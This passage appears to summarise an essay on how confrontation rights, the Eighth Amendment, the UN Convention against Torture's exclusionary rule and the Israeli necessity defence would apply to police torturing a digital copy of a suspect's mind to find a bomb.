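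If the copy is not Joe, Joe might rely on the Sixth Amendment, which lets a defendant confront the witnesses against him. The obvious witness is the copy, but a court may not want to let software testify. The essay suggests judges would be more likely to treat Matt, who obtained the confession, as an expert witness, and the copy as his way of examining data.

Whether the jury hears the confession could depend on whether the statement counts as the copy's or Matt's. The right of confrontation applies to "testimonial" statements, which American courts have defined partly by whether their main purpose was to accuse someone of a crime. The copy did not know that it was helping the prosecution, so its statement might not be testimonial, and a court could admit it more easily. The police might then benefit from having deceived the copy, which would be a strange result. Matt knew that he was helping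 the prosecution, so if the statement counts as his, he has to be available for questioning at the trial.

The essay also discusses whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment would apply when the police then leave the copy to live through 1,000 years a minute. Judges who think the meaning of cruelty changes with society might protect the copy, but those who ask what the founders would have considered cruel almost certainly would not. The founders might have regarded the copy as property. Even if the ban did apply, it would do little for the copy in the standard case, because the police want information and are not punishing it.

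Article 15 of the United Nations convention may be simpler to apply than these American rules. It bars courts from using "any statement" made as a result of torture as evidence in any proceedings, whether or not the defendant made it. If the law protects the copy, a judge can exclude its confession from the original's trial without deciding whether they are the same person. Article 15 does not apply to the statements of a copy the law does not protect, but the judge would still have to exclude the original's own confession if the police got it by torturing him with the copy's screams.

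Article 15 covers only statements, so it does not settle whether prosecutors can use the bomb or the fingerprints on it. In Gäfgen's trial, the German court excluded everything he had told investigators after the threat, but it admitted the boy's body and the tyre tracks his car had left nearby. He then confessed again in court. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial fair by 11 votes to 6, because his conviction rested on the new confession. The six dissenting judges argued that prosecutors should never use physical evidence obtained by violating Article 3.

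According to the majority, prosecutors can never rely on physical evidence of guilt that comes directly from torture. If the treatment was only inhuman, they can sometimes use such evidence, as long as it does not affect the verdict or the sentence. So if a judge, influenced by the lack of lasting harm after a reset, classed the interrogation as inhuman treatment rather than torture, prosecutors might be able to use the physical evidence it produced, within that limit.

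None of these rules of evidence would stop the police from searching the address. The Supreme Court of Israel also treated the authority to use force as a separate issue from whether the resulting evidence is admissible. With 1,000 lives at risk, the police might accept that they could not convict the bomber, and if the law does not protect the copy, little else may deter them.

The officers' excuse would weaken once they had found the bomb. In Israel, the necessity defence covers only acts that prevent future harm. The Israel Democracy Institute points this out in discussing suspects whose interrogators seemed to want confessions to murders already committed. Officers who ran the copy again only to strengthen the case against the original suspect could not use that defence.

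If the law protects the copy, the officers' recordings of the interrogation could be used against them. Article 15 of the UN Convention against Torture bars courts from using statements obtained by torture, except to prove, against a person accused of torture, that the statement was made. Prosecutors could therefore play the copy's confession at the officers' trial, but not at the suspect's.
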